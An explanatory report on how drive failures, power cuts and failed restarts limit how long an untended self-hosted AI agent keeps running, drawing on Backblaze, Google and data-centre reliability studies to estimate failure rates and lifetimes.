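# Hardware failure and power loss as limits on how long a self-hosted AI agent runs untended

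## What must keep working for a self-hosted agent to run, and how is its lifespan measured?

A self-hosted AI agent is a program that runs on a computer its operator owns and uses a language model to carry out tasks with little prompting, such as answering mail or looking things up on the web. The model may run on the same computer, or the program may reach it over the internet. Either way, the agent stops when a part of the operator's computer fails permanently, or when the power goes out and the computer does not restart afterwards. How long the agent would run untended, with nobody to repair, restart, clean, move or check the machine, therefore depends mostly on drives, fans, power supplies and the local grid. Engineers keep statistics on all of these, but an estimate based on them has to assume that the software keeps working.

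An agent on a small computer in a spare room can keep running after its operator dies or loses interest. The household still pays for electricity and has no particular reason to unplug such a small device, so the agent keeps checking a mailbox that nobody reads.

In Ashita Orbis' *The Container That Forgot to Stop*, the operator describes leaving an agent alone on an office laptop for 23 days in early 2026, apart from glancing at the summaries it posted to a chat channel. Around March 5 the subscription to the hosted model lapsed. Two days later the operator logged in and found the laptop still on and the scheduler still sending a request every ten minutes, which the model's provider refused each time. The account failed before the hardware did, but the agent's software had been up for only 25 days, far too short a time to test a laptop. The same lapse could easily occur if the owner died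 and their payment card stopped working, so the hardware limit can be observed only if the accounts stay paid.

Hu and Fangting (2026) argue in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that an agent running on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of independent computers maintain together, stops only when it runs out of money. Anyone can then restart it, they argue, by adding funds to its wallet, even decades later. An agent hosted on a single computer at home also depends on that computer continuing to work.

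### Two home set-ups

OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, runs in both of the usual home arrangements. In the lighter one, only the agent runs at home, and it sends requests to a language model in a provider's data centre. OpenClaw's *Raspberry Pi* guide covers running the agent on a single-board computer that costs $35 to $80, with at least 1 GB of memory, a memory card or small solid-state drive, the official power adapter and a network connection. OpenClaw advises against running a model on the Pi, since even small ones are too slow to be useful. An old laptop can also host the agent. Small (2026) describes an 18-year-old founder whose agent runs around the clock on a MacBook that is never closed.

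In the heavier arrangement, the model also runs at home. NVIDIA publishes instructions, last updated in October 2026, for running OpenClaw and its model together on a machine with a GeForce RTX graphics card. An August version, *Install a local-first AI agent*, suggests Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model (anyone may download its trained parameters), for cards with 24 GB of memory or more. Hardware Corner's *OpenClaw (local)* guide gives 24 to 32 GB of graphics memory as the practical starting point for a local model, compared with 8 to 16 GB of ordinary memory and no graphics card for a hosted one.

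| What must work | Small computer, hosted model | Desktop, model on its own card |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Memory card or small solid-state drive | Solid-state drive, sometimes a hard drive |
| Board, processor, memory | Usually a single board | Motherboard with separate processor and memory |
| Power supply | Plug-in adapter | Internal unit, usually with a fan |
| Cooling | Heat sink, perhaps one small fan | Several fans |
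| Graphics card | None | One, with fans of its own |
| Router and internet line | For every request to the model | For messages and web pages |
| Mains electricity | A few watts | Up to several hundred watts |

Both machines need a working router. If the router failed, the desktop could still generate text, but it could not receive messages or fetch pages. The small computer also depends on the provider's data centre, which has staff and falls outside the estimate. Neither machine, as normally built, has a backup for any part, and this matters most for the later arithmetic.

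### Interruptions and permanent stops

An interruption is a stop that the machine recovers from without human help. A permanent stop lasts until a person intervenes, even if the repair would be trivial.

In *I Let My AI Agent Run for 50 Days*, the agent itself, bylined as Clavis, reports 66 unexpected reboots on a 2014 MacBook Pro. The laptop's battery is dead, so even a momentary loss of mains power shuts it down. The agent kept its state in files and resumed after every reboot. This is limited evidence that restarts are safe. If each restart had a 4% chance of failing, an agent would still get through 66 in a row about one time in fifteen, and an agent that had stopped for good at the third power cut would not have published an article.

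Whether a fault ends the run depends largely on whether someone is home to fix it. The blog Agent Fred, which belongs to a home agent that went offline while its owner was far away, lists everyday causes such as a power cut, a full disk, and a child unplugging the machine to charge a tablet. Someone at home can quickly plug the machine back in or reset a tripped breaker. With nobody there, a tripped breaker ends the run just as a burnt-out motherboard would. Even hardware faults can have simple fixes. A home operator writing for Red Hat had three motherboards fail over the years, but on two of them only the drive port had died, so an adapter solved the problem. If the machines had been untended, all three failures would have ended the run.

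Data-centre records suggest that a reboot can fix many hardware outages. Schroeder and Gibson, in *Disk failures in the real world* (2007), studied repair logs from sites with about 100,000 disks in total. In one cluster of 765 machines, processors accounted for 44% of the outages that staff traced to hardware, memory for 29% and disks for 16%. Many of the processor and memory outages came from data errors too numerous for the built-in correction to handle, and a reboot brought the machine back. Staff replaced the drive in about 90% of the disk problems. The cluster had staff to reboot its machines, but an untended home computer that freezes in the same way stays frozen unless it has a watchdog, a timer that restarts the machine when the software stops responding.

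So counts of replaced parts leave out some faults that would end an untended run and include others that would not. Klein (2023) explains in *What 10 Years of Drive Stats Data Can Tell Us* that the storage company Backblaze records a failure when a drive will not spin up or stay in sync with its array, and also when staff remove a drive early because of warning signs. Schroeder and Gibson cite a manufacturer that found nothing wrong with 43% of the disks its customers returned. A machine in a spare room would keep using such a disk, perhaps for years. These two errors bias an estimate in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

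### Counting failures

The usual measure is the annualized failure rate, or AFR. One device running for one day makes one device-day, and

AFR = failures / (device-days / 365), as a percentage.

In Klein's worked example, 1,339 failures in 21,408,175 drive-days give an annualized failure rate of 2.28%. The formula counts each drive for the time it ran, whether that was three weeks or the whole quarter.

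Suppose a club switches on 100 identical small computers on the same day. In the first year, 4 fail and members sell 16 that still work. In the second year, 6 more fail and members sell none. For simplicity, assume that failures and sales happen at mid-year on average.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Running at the start | 100 | 80 |
| Failed | 4 | 6 |
| Sold while working | 16 | 0 |
| Device-days | 32,850 | 28,105 |
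| Device-years | 90 | 77 |
| Failures per device-year | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| Estimated survival at year's end | 96% | 88% |

Over both years, the AFR is 10 failures in 167 device-years, or 6.0%. This combined figure does not show that the hazard rate, the rate of failure at a given age among devices still working at that age, rose from 4.4% in the first year to 7.8% in the second. A rise of this kind as parts age is called wear-out. The last row of the table is the survival curve, the share of machines still running after a given time.

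The 16 machines that members sold are censored, meaning that they left the data before they failed. The club knows only that each lasted at least about half a year. Counting them as failures would put survival after two years at 74%, which is much too low. Averaging the ages of only the machines that failed is a worse mistake. Those ten lasted 1.1 years on average, but the club can learn almost nothing from that about the 74 still running. The same problem occurs in real data. By Klein's count, Backblaze's failed 4-terabyte drives lasted a little over three years on average, while the ones still running averaged seven years old.

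The most relevant records are heavily censored. Siemroth and Park, in *Are There Manufacturer Differences in Hard-Drive Reliability?*, analysed the Backblaze data up to mid-2025 and found that the company had removed about 31% of the drives while they still worked, largely to make room for bigger ones. Statistical methods can handle this by treating a drive removed at five years as one whose life was longer than five years, but they can't supply the missing observations. Siemroth and Park could follow only 0.52% of the drives for more than ten years, so there is little data on the ages an untended machine would reach if it kept running that long.

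### From a failure rate to a lifetime

Suppose that the hazard rate stays at a constant value h per year. In each short stretch of time dt, a fraction h·dt of the surviving machines fails. The share still running then follows

S(t) = exp(−ht).

Mean life is the area under this curve, which is 1/h. Median life, the age by which half the machines have stopped, is the solution to exp(−ht) = 0.5, or about 0.69/h. If h is 5% a year, 78% of machines are still running after five years, the median life is 14 years and the mean is 20. The mean is longer because a few machines last a very long time, and only 37% of machines reach it. The median is the better guide to how long a single machine will last.

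The AFR, measured in failures per device-year, is an estimate of h. The chance that a device fails within a year is a little lower, at 1 − exp(−h), because devices that fail early in the year are no longer running to fail later. The difference is negligible at an AFR of 5%, where the chance is 4.9%, but matters at 30%, where the chance is 26%.

Since the agent needs every part, the machine survives only if all of them do. Multiplying the survival curves of the parts adds up the exponents:

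exp(−h₁t) × exp(−h₂t) × … = exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + …)t).

The hazards of the parts a machine needs add together. If five parts each have a hazard of 2% a year (an invented figure), any one of them alone has a median life of 35 years, but a machine that needs all five has a hazard of 10% a year and a median life of 6.9 years. Adding a graphics card with a hazard of 5% a year lowers the median to 4.6 years.

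Power cuts add to the same sum through the restart probability, the chance that the machine and its agent resume without help. Two cuts a year with a restart probability of 95% give a hazard of 2 × 0.05, or 10% a year, as much as the five parts put together. (These numbers too are invented.) The interruption itself does the agent almost no harm, but each cut brings another chance that it won't restart.

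The parts' hazards can be added at any age, even if they change over time, as long as the parts fail independently. Failures are not entirely independent, because heat and voltage surges reach several parts at once. Schroeder and Gibson also found that weeks with many disk replacements tended to follow one another, with a correlation of 0.72 between one week and the next. In a machine without spares, the simple sum somewhat overstates the risk of failure, because it counts a surge that destroys two parts as two failures when the machine stops only once.

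The assumption of a constant hazard is less secure. In Schroeder and Gibson's logs, disk replacement rates climbed from early on, without the flat stretch of some years that the textbook "bathtub curve" puts between early failures and wear-out. By the fourth and fifth years, staff in one cluster were replacing disks at 7 to 10 times the rate that the datasheets implied. Those disks date from the early 2000s, and the newer drives that Siemroth and Park studied show flatter curves for most manufacturers over the first five years. One standard remedy, which Siemroth and Park also use, is the Weibull model, in which the hazard varies with age as t^(α−1). An α above 1 means wear-out, and an α of 1 gives a constant hazard. The simple exponential model is adequate over the ages that the data cover, but its mean life of 1/h is harder to trust because it often lies decades beyond the age of the oldest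 device observed.

### Why a million hours is not 114 years

Most people encounter this problem in datasheets. A datasheet may list a drive's "mean time between failures" (MTBF) as 1,000,000 hours, or use "mean time to failure" (MTTF), the more accurate name for a part that nobody repairs. A million hours is 114 years at 8,760 hours per year, but the figure does not mean that an individual drive will last that long.

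Toshiba's *Reliability of Enterprise Hard Disk Drives* (2015) explains that an operator running 1,000 drives with a mean time to failure of 1,000,000 hours should expect a failure about every 1,000 hours. The figure applies only within the warranty period, typically five years for this class of drive, so it doesn't predict how often drives fail from year six on. Someone who ran one drive at a time and replaced it every five years could expect the first failure after 114 years and 22 replacements. With 8,760 hours in a year, the annual failure rate is 8,760 / 1,000,000, or 0.876%, which comes to a little over 4% of drives across the five years.

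According to Seagate's *Hard disk drive reliability and MTBF / AFR*, manufacturers estimate mean time between failures (MTBF) by running a large batch of drives for a few weeks or months and extrapolating. If 2,000 drives run for 500 hours each and one fails, the estimated MTBF is a million hours, even though no drive has run for more than three weeks. By the same arithmetic, if one thirty-year-old in a thousand dies in a given year, thirty-year-olds have a "mean time to failure" of 1,000 years. MTBF therefore doesn't predict how long a single drive will last.

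Datasheets also tend to understate how often drives fail in their early years. Seagate, which has replaced MTBF with AFR, says that MTBF in the field is typically 50 to 60% of the projected MTBF. Schroeder and Gibson found a bigger gap. Customers replaced about 3% of disks a year, whereas an MTBF of a million hours implies 0.88%. Some of the replaced disks were probably healthy, but even after adjusting for that, most of the replacement rates were more than twice the datasheet rate. Even an accurate annual rate of 3% doesn't imply a mean life of 33 years, because the rate can rise as disks age. The oldest disks in the study entered service in 1998, and in 2005 their owner was replacing 24% of them a year.

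### Existing estimates

Nobody appears to have published a lifespan estimate for abandoned self-hosted agents. Any figure has to be calculated from related data on drives and graphics cards in data centres and from utilities' records of power cuts, so it has the weaknesses of each source.

Researchers use the word "lifespan" for agents in other senses. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tests how well an agent answers questions from its accumulated memory as the number of sessions grows. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) comes closer in form, with a survival curve for 15,082 accounts on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. It defines lifespan as the time between an account's first and last observed action, so it measures posting rather than how long the agent runs. The median lifespan was 2.48 minutes, and 13.1% of accounts were still active after 72 hours. The mean fell from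 85 hours for the earliest accounts to 0.7 hours for the latest, but part of that fall must be censoring, since an account that joined just before the data ended could not have a long recorded lifespan.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) followed Moltbook for longer and found that the number of agents active in a week dropped more than tenfold from a peak near 124,000. All of them ran on OpenClaw. Presumably most of the owners moved on to something else, since it is very unlikely that nine in ten of their computers broke within months. It is unknown how many of the machines are still switched on.

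## How long do hard drives last?

Hard drives have longer and more detailed public failure records than the other parts of a home computer. Most of those records come from Backblaze, a cloud storage company that has published daily logs of its drives since 2013. The logs covered about 354,000 drives in mid-2026. These drives run in staffed data centres, so their failure rates need adjusting before they apply to a drive at home. Many home agents run from a solid-state drive or memory card instead of a hard drive, and these fail in other ways.

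### How Backblaze counts a failure

Backblaze's report for the third quarter of 2025 explains how the company counts drive failures. Every few minutes, a program on each storage server logs the drives' SMART attributes, which are a drive's readings of its own health, such as its temperature and the number of sectors it cannot read. A drive that disappears from these logs counts as failed until it reappears. Because a loose cable can also make a drive disappear, the company checks the missing serial numbers against its repair tickets. A ticket to replace the drive confirms the failure, but a drive that staff had installed only as a stand-in doesn't count.

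Staff replace a drive mainly because it reports data it cannot read even after error correction. An untended machine with such a drive might run for another year, or it might crash the same week if the damaged spot held part of the operating system.

The method also counts some working drives as failed. One 16-terabyte Toshiba model had an AFR of 16.95% in the third quarter of 2025 because staff had pulled drives out to update their firmware, the software built into the drive. The rate fell to 4.14% the next quarter. Backblaze (2026) acknowledged in its first-quarter report that it has probably also under-reported drives that die on their first day, because the program can detect a missing drive only if it logged that drive the day before. This gap hardly matters for an untended agent, since the owner would still have been there on the first day to return the drive.

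### Failure rates in 2025 and 2026

Doyle (2026), in *Q2 2026 Drive Stats*, reported 1,498 failures in 31,553,350 drive-days for the second quarter of 2026, so

AFR = 1,498 / (31,553,350 / 365) = 1.73%.

That is high by recent standards. Backblaze put the rate for the whole of 2025 at 1.36%, and Backblaze (2026) gave 1.13% for the last quarter of that year. The first quarter of 2026 came to 1.24%, with 1,030 failures in 30,203,180 drive-days. (Backblaze swapped the captions of two tables in its first-quarter report, so the table labelled quarterly holds the lifetime totals.)

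The increase of 468 failures is too large to be explained by chance. If drives fail independently, two counts of this size would typically differ by about 50. Most of the extra failures were in old drives. Thirteen models had an average age of about five years or more, and their combined failure rate rose from 1.70% to 2.77% between the two quarters, while the rate for all other models rose from 0.93% to 1.07%. Three of the older models, a 12-terabyte HGST, a 14-terabyte Toshiba and an 8-terabyte Seagate, account for 242 of the 468 extra failures.

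This looks like wear-out, though some of the jump may have another cause, such as the kind of maintenance work that inflated the Toshiba figure in 2025. The drives were only three months older than in the previous quarter, and ageing alone would hardly raise a failure rate by 60% in that time. The split by age is still more useful for a home estimate than the overall 1.73%, which depends on how many new drives Backblaze has bought recently.

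### Failure by age

Backblaze compared its drives with the textbook bathtub curve in 2013, 2021 and 2025. The calculation groups all drive-days into 91-day blocks by drive age and applies the AFR formula within each block to estimate the hazard rate at that age. Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?*, from October 2025, plots the three curves on one chart.

| Analysis | Drives, roughly | Highest rate | Age at that point |
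|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 25,000 | 13.73% | 3 years 3 months |
| 2021 | 207,000 | 14.24% | 7 years 9 months |
| 2025 | 317,000 | 4.25% | 10 years 3 months |

The 2013 curve did resemble a bathtub. According to Backblaze's *Drive Failure Over Time* (2021), drives failed at 5.1% a year for the first 18 months, at 1.4% until the end of the third year and at 11.8% in the fourth. At these rates, about 80% of drives are still running after four years. The drives were consumer models. Staff had bought many of them as external drives and removed them from their cases, which could have knocked them. The company also blames the aftermath of the 2011 floods in Thailand, when drives became expensive and manufacturers shortened their warranties.

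By 2025 the early failures had almost disappeared, with a rate of about 1.3% in the first year. *The Bathtub Curve* (2025), a blog post on the economics of storage, suggests that warranties explain this. A manufacturer pays only for drives that fail within their five-year warranty, so it has good reason to eliminate early defects. The post estimates from the chart that the rate averages about 1.6% over the first five years, so about 8% of drives fail under warranty. The rate stays below 3% for the next three years, drops to around 1% between years eight and ten, and then climbs to its peak.

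If those rates applied to a single drive, its cumulative hazard over ten years would be at most 5 × 1.6% + 5 × 3%, or 23%. It would then have at least a 79% chance of lasting that long.

Backblaze's 2021 estimates were less optimistic, and they conflict. In October 2021 the company put the chance that a drive survives six years at 88%. In December it updated its 2013 article *How Long Do Disk Drives Last?* with a survival curve that passed through 90% at four years and 65% at six, and extended the curve to estimate a median life of six years and nine months. Drives would have to fail at about 16% a year to go from 90% to 65% in two years. The 2021 annual failure rates stayed under 4% until five and a half years, so the 88% estimate fits them much better, and the estimated median is probably too short.

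All three curves become unreliable at the oldest ages, because few drives are that old. In 2021 Backblaze recorded fewer than ten failures a quarter among drives older than six years. A count of nine could easily have been five or fifteen by chance, so the 14.24% peak is a rough figure.

### What early retirement does to the curve

The 2025 peak of 4.25% is hard to reconcile with the higher failure rates of some old drives a year later. In Doyle's table for the second quarter of 2026, the annual failure rate was 7.63% for a 12-terabyte HGST model with an average age of seven years, 8.26% for a 14-terabyte Seagate averaging five and a half years, and 9.33% for a 10-terabyte Seagate averaging eight and a half. The Seagate rates are uncertain because there are only about a thousand drives of each model (the 9.33% comes from 22 failures), but the HGST rate comes from 180 failures among almost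 10,000 drives. The 14-terabyte Seagate has had a high failure rate throughout its life, so the cause is probably the model more than its age.

This is partly because the curve averages over every model Backblaze has at a given age, and good models can outnumber bad ones. It is also because the company retires drives. Suppose it has 1,000 seven-year-old drives, 500 of a model that fails at 2% a year and 500 of a model that fails at 10%. Together they fail at 6%. If the company retires the worse model, the rate for seven-year-old drives falls to 2%, although no drive has improved. Somebody who bought one of these drives seven years ago, and couldn't have known which model would age badly, still faces the 6% rate.

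Drives of one 8-terabyte HGST model failed at a rate of 10.29% a year in the last quarter of 2025, when they were about seven and a half years old. Staff ruled out temperature, suspected vibration, and decided to move the data off the drives. The model had no failures in the next quarter and was missing from the table the quarter after that.

Retiring working drives doesn't always bias the curve. A drive retired only to make room for a bigger one is no more likely to be failing than one that stays, so the failure rate among the remaining drives is still a fair estimate. Between the first two quarters of 2026, the count of one 8-terabyte Seagate model fell from 8,910 to 6,903, but only 63 of these drives failed in that half-year, so more than 1,900 must have been retired while they still worked. Siemroth and Park counted 146,943 working drives that Backblaze had removed by mid-2025, but it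 isn't easy to tell from its records how many were removed for being too small and how many belonged to models that were becoming unreliable.

Drives don't become more reliable than new after eight years, so the dip to 1% between years eight and ten probably means that the drives left at that age belong to unusually good models. Even these may be starting to wear out. The failure rates of Backblaze's two large groups of 8-terabyte Seagates, both around nine years old, rose from 1.2% and 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026 to 3.4% and 2.5% in the second. Still, a failure rate of about 3% at nine years means that a good drive can last a long time.

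### Maker, heat and location

Siemroth and Park tried to separate several influences that a plain failure rate mixes together. They had 443,156 drives with 1.66 million years of running time between them, and they fitted two kinds of survival model. In the Cox model, the hazard of a drive at age t is

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) · exp(x′β).

λ₀(t) is a baseline hazard that can take any shape, x lists the drive's characteristics (maker, capacity, physical size, installation year and average temperature), and β holds a weight for each. A change in one characteristic multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age. For example, a weight of −0.89 for HGST means an HGST drive has exp(−0.89), or 41%, of the hazard of a comparable Seagate drive. The Weibull model works the same way but fixes the shape of the baseline.

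With Seagate at 100%, the Weibull estimates were 41% for HGST, 52% for Western Digital and 107% for Toshiba. The Cox estimates were within two percentage points of these. The standard errors are tiny because there are so many drives, but they understate the uncertainty in the ratios. When Siemroth and Park excluded about 90,000 drives that had left Backblaze's fleet before it began recording locations in 2023, HGST's figure doubled to 83%. HGST's lead therefore depends heavily on drives that are no longer in the fleet, and Western Digital has since absorbed the brand.

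The 107% ratio for Toshiba averages over two periods with different failure rates. Young Toshiba drives failed at about 1% a year, half the Seagate rate. Between 50 and 100 months of age, their rate jumped to 6 to 7% a year, while the other makers mostly stayed at 3% or less. The jump may also come from particular Toshiba models. Backblaze now has about 37,000 Toshiba drives of 14 terabytes with an average age of five and a half years, and in the first two quarters of 2026 they failed at 1.03% and 1.94%.

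For someone with one drive, the model matters at least as much as the maker, but a new model's record is too short to help. In mid-2026, a one-year-old 24-terabyte Seagate model had an annual failure rate of 3.30%, six times that of a slightly older 22-terabyte Western Digital model.

Heat had a modest effect. Each extra degree Celsius of average drive temperature raised the hazard of failure by 2.1%, which compounds to 23% over ten degrees. Most of the drives averaged between 22.5 and 40°C, so the estimate is weak evidence about hotter drives.

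Location within Backblaze's data centres mattered more. Siemroth and Park compared seven clusters (groups of servers that share equipment) and found that drives in the worst cluster failed at 2.6 times the rate of those in the best, with age, maker, capacity and temperature held constant. The figure for the best cluster has a wide margin of error, so the true gap may be smaller. If professionally run sites differ by anything like this much for unmeasured reasons, homes presumably differ more.

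### From a data centre to a spare room

Backblaze mostly buys enterprise drives, which manufacturers build for constant use, while a home computer is more likely to contain a consumer model. The difference in reliability may be small. Backblaze says it saw little difference when it tested the two classes side by side. In an older comparison of its drives, reposted on TechPowerUp, an enterprise model failed only slightly less often than a consumer model of similar age.

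Google found higher failure rates in consumer drives, but its data is nearly twenty years old. *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population* (Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso, 2007) covers more than 100,000 consumer drives of 80 to 400 gigabytes in the company's data centres. The AFR ranged from 1.7% in the first year to over 8.6% among three-year-old drives. The paper attributes the high figure more to the particular models of that vintage than to ageing. Together with Backblaze's 2013 results, this shows that consumer drives used to fail often in data centres, but enterprise drives of the time were not obviously better, so when a drive was made may matter more than whether it is a consumer or enterprise model.

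Google's temperature results partly contradict Backblaze's. Pinheiro and colleagues found that cooler drives failed more often than drives at moderate temperatures, and that failure rates rose slightly only among the hottest drives. The exception was drives aged three and four years, which failed more often when they ran hot. An untended drive spends most of its life older than that, so it seems safer to assume that heat does some harm.

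Homes are also dustier, and people knock computers or switch them off. *Cycles, Cells and Platters* (Nightingale, Douceur and Orgovan, 2011) gives these as reasons to expect more failures in consumer machines. It uses crash reports from about 950,000 consumer PCs over eight months of 2008. Among machines with at least 30 days of running time, 1 in 270 crashed because it could not read from its disk, and 1 in 3.5 of those crashed the same way again. These figures can't be turned into a failure rate for drives, because a computer whose drive has died for good cannot restart and send a report. The data therefore leave out the failures that would end an agent's run. The study also has no dust or temperature readings, and nobody seems to have measured what dust does to a drive in a home over ten years.

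Backblaze's staff also prevent some failures, which nobody does for an untended drive. In early 2026, one group of drives turned out to have two mechanical faults, one of them triggered by power cycling, so the company stopped sending new data to them and power-cycled them less often. It also tests drives before using them.

Some differences favour the home drive. It usually sits alone, whereas a Backblaze server holds up to 60 drives that shake each other. An agent that answers mail also gives the drive little work, although Pinheiro and colleagues found that workload mattered less than people had assumed. Data centres also count some usable drives as failed, and these made up 15 to 60% of recorded failures in earlier work that Pinheiro and colleagues cite. However, Backblaze spreads its customers' data over 20 servers and can keep running after losing a drive, while a home machine without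 a mirrored drive stops.

### A range for one untended drive

There is no formula for combining these considerations, but they narrow the range of plausible failure rates. The lowest reasonable rate for the first five years is about 1.5% a year. That is close to Backblaze's recent average of 1.6%, and it assumes that the advantages and drawbacks of running a drive at home cancel out.

The high estimate is for a drive that runs 15 degrees hotter than a typical Backblaze drive, which multiplies the hazard by 1.021¹⁵, or 1.37. It also includes a factor of about 1.6 for a room worse than an average site, based on the ratio between Backblaze's worst cluster and the middle of its range. This gives 1.6% × 1.37 × 1.6, or 3.5%, rounded up to 4% to allow for some dust. The central estimate of 2.5% includes the room factor but not the temperature factor.

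The estimates for years five to ten start from the 2.77% rate for Backblaze's older models in the second quarter of 2026. The low estimate is this figure rounded to 3%. Multiplying it by 1.6 gives 4.4%, which is raised to 5% for the central estimate because Backblaze retires some of its worst models early. The high estimate is 10%, slightly above the rate for the worst of the old models still in service. There is very little evidence beyond ten years, and the rates in the table for those years are guesses that assume drives continue to wear out.

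| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard per year, age 0 to 5 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Hazard per year, age 5 to 10 | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Hazard per year, over 10 (assumed) | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Still working after 5 years | 93% | 88% | 82% |
| Still working after 10 years | 80% | 69% | 50% |
| Median life | 19 years | 13 years | 10 years |

A reasonable single estimate of the failure rate over a drive's whole first decade is about 4% a year, with a range of 2 to 7%. Schroeder and Gibson found that replacement rates of 2 to 4% a year were common, which is within that range.

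These figures are for a new drive. Someone who sets up an agent on an old desktop may start with a drive that is already six or seven years old, and in the central case a drive that age has about a 20% chance of failing within four years. The long medians are also less reliable than the short one. In the high case, half the drives have failed by the age of ten, which is within the range Backblaze has observed, but the 19-year median in the low case relies on guesses about the last nine years.

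## How long do solid-state drives last?

A recent laptop or desktop usually starts from a solid-state drive, which stores data in flash memory chips and has no moving parts. *KORAL* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in these drives, calls them the standard choice for personal computers. Some desktops also have a hard drive for bulk storage, but it can fail without stopping an agent whose files are all on the solid-state drive. Much less failure data exists for solid-state drives than for hard drives. Backblaze's logs include only about 3,900 solid-state drives, and Doyle's quarterly failure rates exclude all boot drives, the ones a server starts from.

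### Wear and rated endurance

A flash cell stores data as electric charge behind a thin insulating layer. Writing and erasing force charge through that layer and damage it slightly, so a cell tolerates only a limited number of program/erase cycles. *PS-WL* (2025), a paper on spreading wear across groups of drives, explains how a drive's controller manages this limit. The controller can't overwrite data in place, so it writes the new version elsewhere. It later reclaims the old space by garbage collection, copying any data still in use out of a block and then erasing the block. It also rotates writes so that all blocks wear at about the same rate. Error correction repairs wrong bits from worn cells until there are too many to repair and data become unreadable.

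Because of all this copying, the flash takes more writes than the computer sends. The ratio between the two is the write amplification, and a drive's endurance is roughly

terabytes written = capacity × program/erase cycles / write amplification.

A 1-terabyte drive with cells that last 3,000 cycles and a write amplification of 3 (both assumed) could take 1,000 terabytes of writes. Manufacturers promise less than the cells can probably take, and 600 terabytes is a common rating for a consumer drive of this size. At 50 gigabytes of writes a day, the drive would reach that rating in 600,000 / 50 = 12,000 days, or about 33 years.

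| Written per day | Years to reach 600 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 GB | 164 |
| 50 GB | 33 |
| 200 GB | 8.2 |
| 1 TB | 1.6 |

An agent that only handles text is unlikely to write even 10 gigabytes a day. Logging a one-kilobyte line every second adds up to 86 megabytes a day. If the program forces each line to disk immediately, the drive writes more, because each line takes a whole page of flash plus the file system's own records. At 20 kilobytes per line, the same log produces 1.7 gigabytes of writes a day. Databases also write more than the data they store, because they usually write each change twice, first to a journal and then to the main file.

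Swapping is the activity most likely to wear out a drive. When a computer runs short of memory, the operating system moves some of the memory's contents to disk and reads them back later. A machine that swaps out 16 gigabytes every 23 minutes writes one terabyte a day, an average of about 12 megabytes per second. This could happen on a desktop whose owner chose a language model slightly too big for its memory.

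Reading the model's weights causes almost no wear. Downloading a 20-gigabyte model uses 0.003% of a 600-terabyte write rating, and the agent can then load the file thousands of times without writing anything. Very heavy reading can disturb neighbouring cells, which the controller then has to rewrite, but *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) found little sign of this in nearly four years of data from Facebook's servers.

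Memory cards, which many single-board computers boot from, contain the same kind of flash in much smaller amounts. If a 32-gigabyte card also tolerated 600 full rewrites, it could handle 19 terabytes of writes, enough for about ten years at 5 gigabytes a day or one year at 50. Cards often have cruder wear levelling than solid-state drives, and nobody seems to publish failure records for them. The rest of this section applies only to solid-state drives.

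### Backblaze's boot drives

Backblaze began installing solid-state boot drives in late 2018. These drives also store logs and temporary files, similar to what a light agent writes, and Backblaze describes most of the models as consumer grade. They are therefore a better match for a home computer than the company's hard drives.

The first comparison with hard-disk boot drives was misleading because the hard disks were much older, some dating from 2013. When Backblaze matched the two groups by average age in 2021, most of the difference in failure rates disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Backblaze Data Shows SSDs Failing Almost as Often as Hard Drives* reported annual failure rates of 1.05% for the solid-state drives and 1.38% for the hard disks. A year later the gap had widened again. Klein gives rates of 0.92% for solid-state drives and 3.55% for hard disks in "year 5", and Backblaze's *The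 SSD Edition* for mid-2022 concluded that solid-state drives were more reliable, at least as boot drives.

These year-5 figures are lifetime rates, which count all failures up to that point, and year 5 is the fifth year of the programme rather than of each drive's life. Even the solid-state boot drives from late 2018 were less than four years old in mid-2022. A year later, the average age of the solid-state boot drives was only 25 months, according to Backblaze's *The SSD Edition* (2023). The comparison therefore couldn't show how five-year-old solid-state drives behave.

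Newer data partly fill this gap. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, counted 235 failures among 3,936 solid-state drives up to June 2026, or 1.40% a year. A single HP model accounts for almost half of them, with 108 failures on 110 drives in 14 drive-years. Amer and Long could not tell whether this was a bad batch or a recording error, so they set the model aside. According to Backblaze's *The SSD Edition* for 2021, staff had used the HP drives only to test a system for moving data between drives, so the recorded failures are probably drives that staff unplugged after the test.

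Without that model, the failure rate is 0.84% a year, based on 124 failures. Amer and Long also give the rate by age, alongside figures for the hard drives that store customers' data.

| Age in years | Solid-state drives, failures per year | Data hard drives, failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.97% | 1.09% |
| 1 to 2 | 0.54% | 1.31% |
| 2 to 3 | 0.77% | 1.52% |
| 3 to 4 | 0.41% | 1.68% |
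| 4 to 5 | 0.55% | 1.84% |
| 5 to 6 | 0.28% | 2.27% |
| 6 to 7 | 0.00% | 2.70% |

At these rates, 96% of solid-state drives would survive their first six years, compared with 91% of the hard drives. Half of the solid-state failures came in the first year, when the owner of a home machine would probably still be around to replace the drive. In years two through six, the failure rate averages 0.55% a year. A solid-state drive that has already run for a year may therefore be safer in an untended machine than a new one, at least if nobody has written heavily to it.

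Amer and Long found no failures after age six (the last row), but they had only 336 drive-years of data at those ages. Even if the true failure rate were 0.9% a year, a sample that small would contain no failures about one time in twenty. They conclude that they can't tell from the data whether wear-out has begun. The figures also depend partly on Backblaze's purchasing decisions, since the company withdrew one model that had pushed the quarterly failure rate up to 1.72% in 2021.

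### Age, writes and firmware

Larger companies have studied many more drives, though mostly older ones. *Flash Reliability in Production* (Schroeder, Lagisetty and Merchant, 2016) covers ten drive models used over six years in Google's data centres. The share of wrong bits rose roughly linearly with the number of program/erase cycles, whereas earlier laboratory work had suggested exponential growth. It kept rising smoothly after drives passed their rated cycle limit, and in accelerated tests it rose sharply only at around three times that limit. If a home drive had the same margin and wrote a terabyte a day, it would reach its rated limit after 1.6 years and the sharp rise after about five. *SSD reliability in the real world*, an article on the study, interpreted the results as showing that age affects reliability and usage doesn't.

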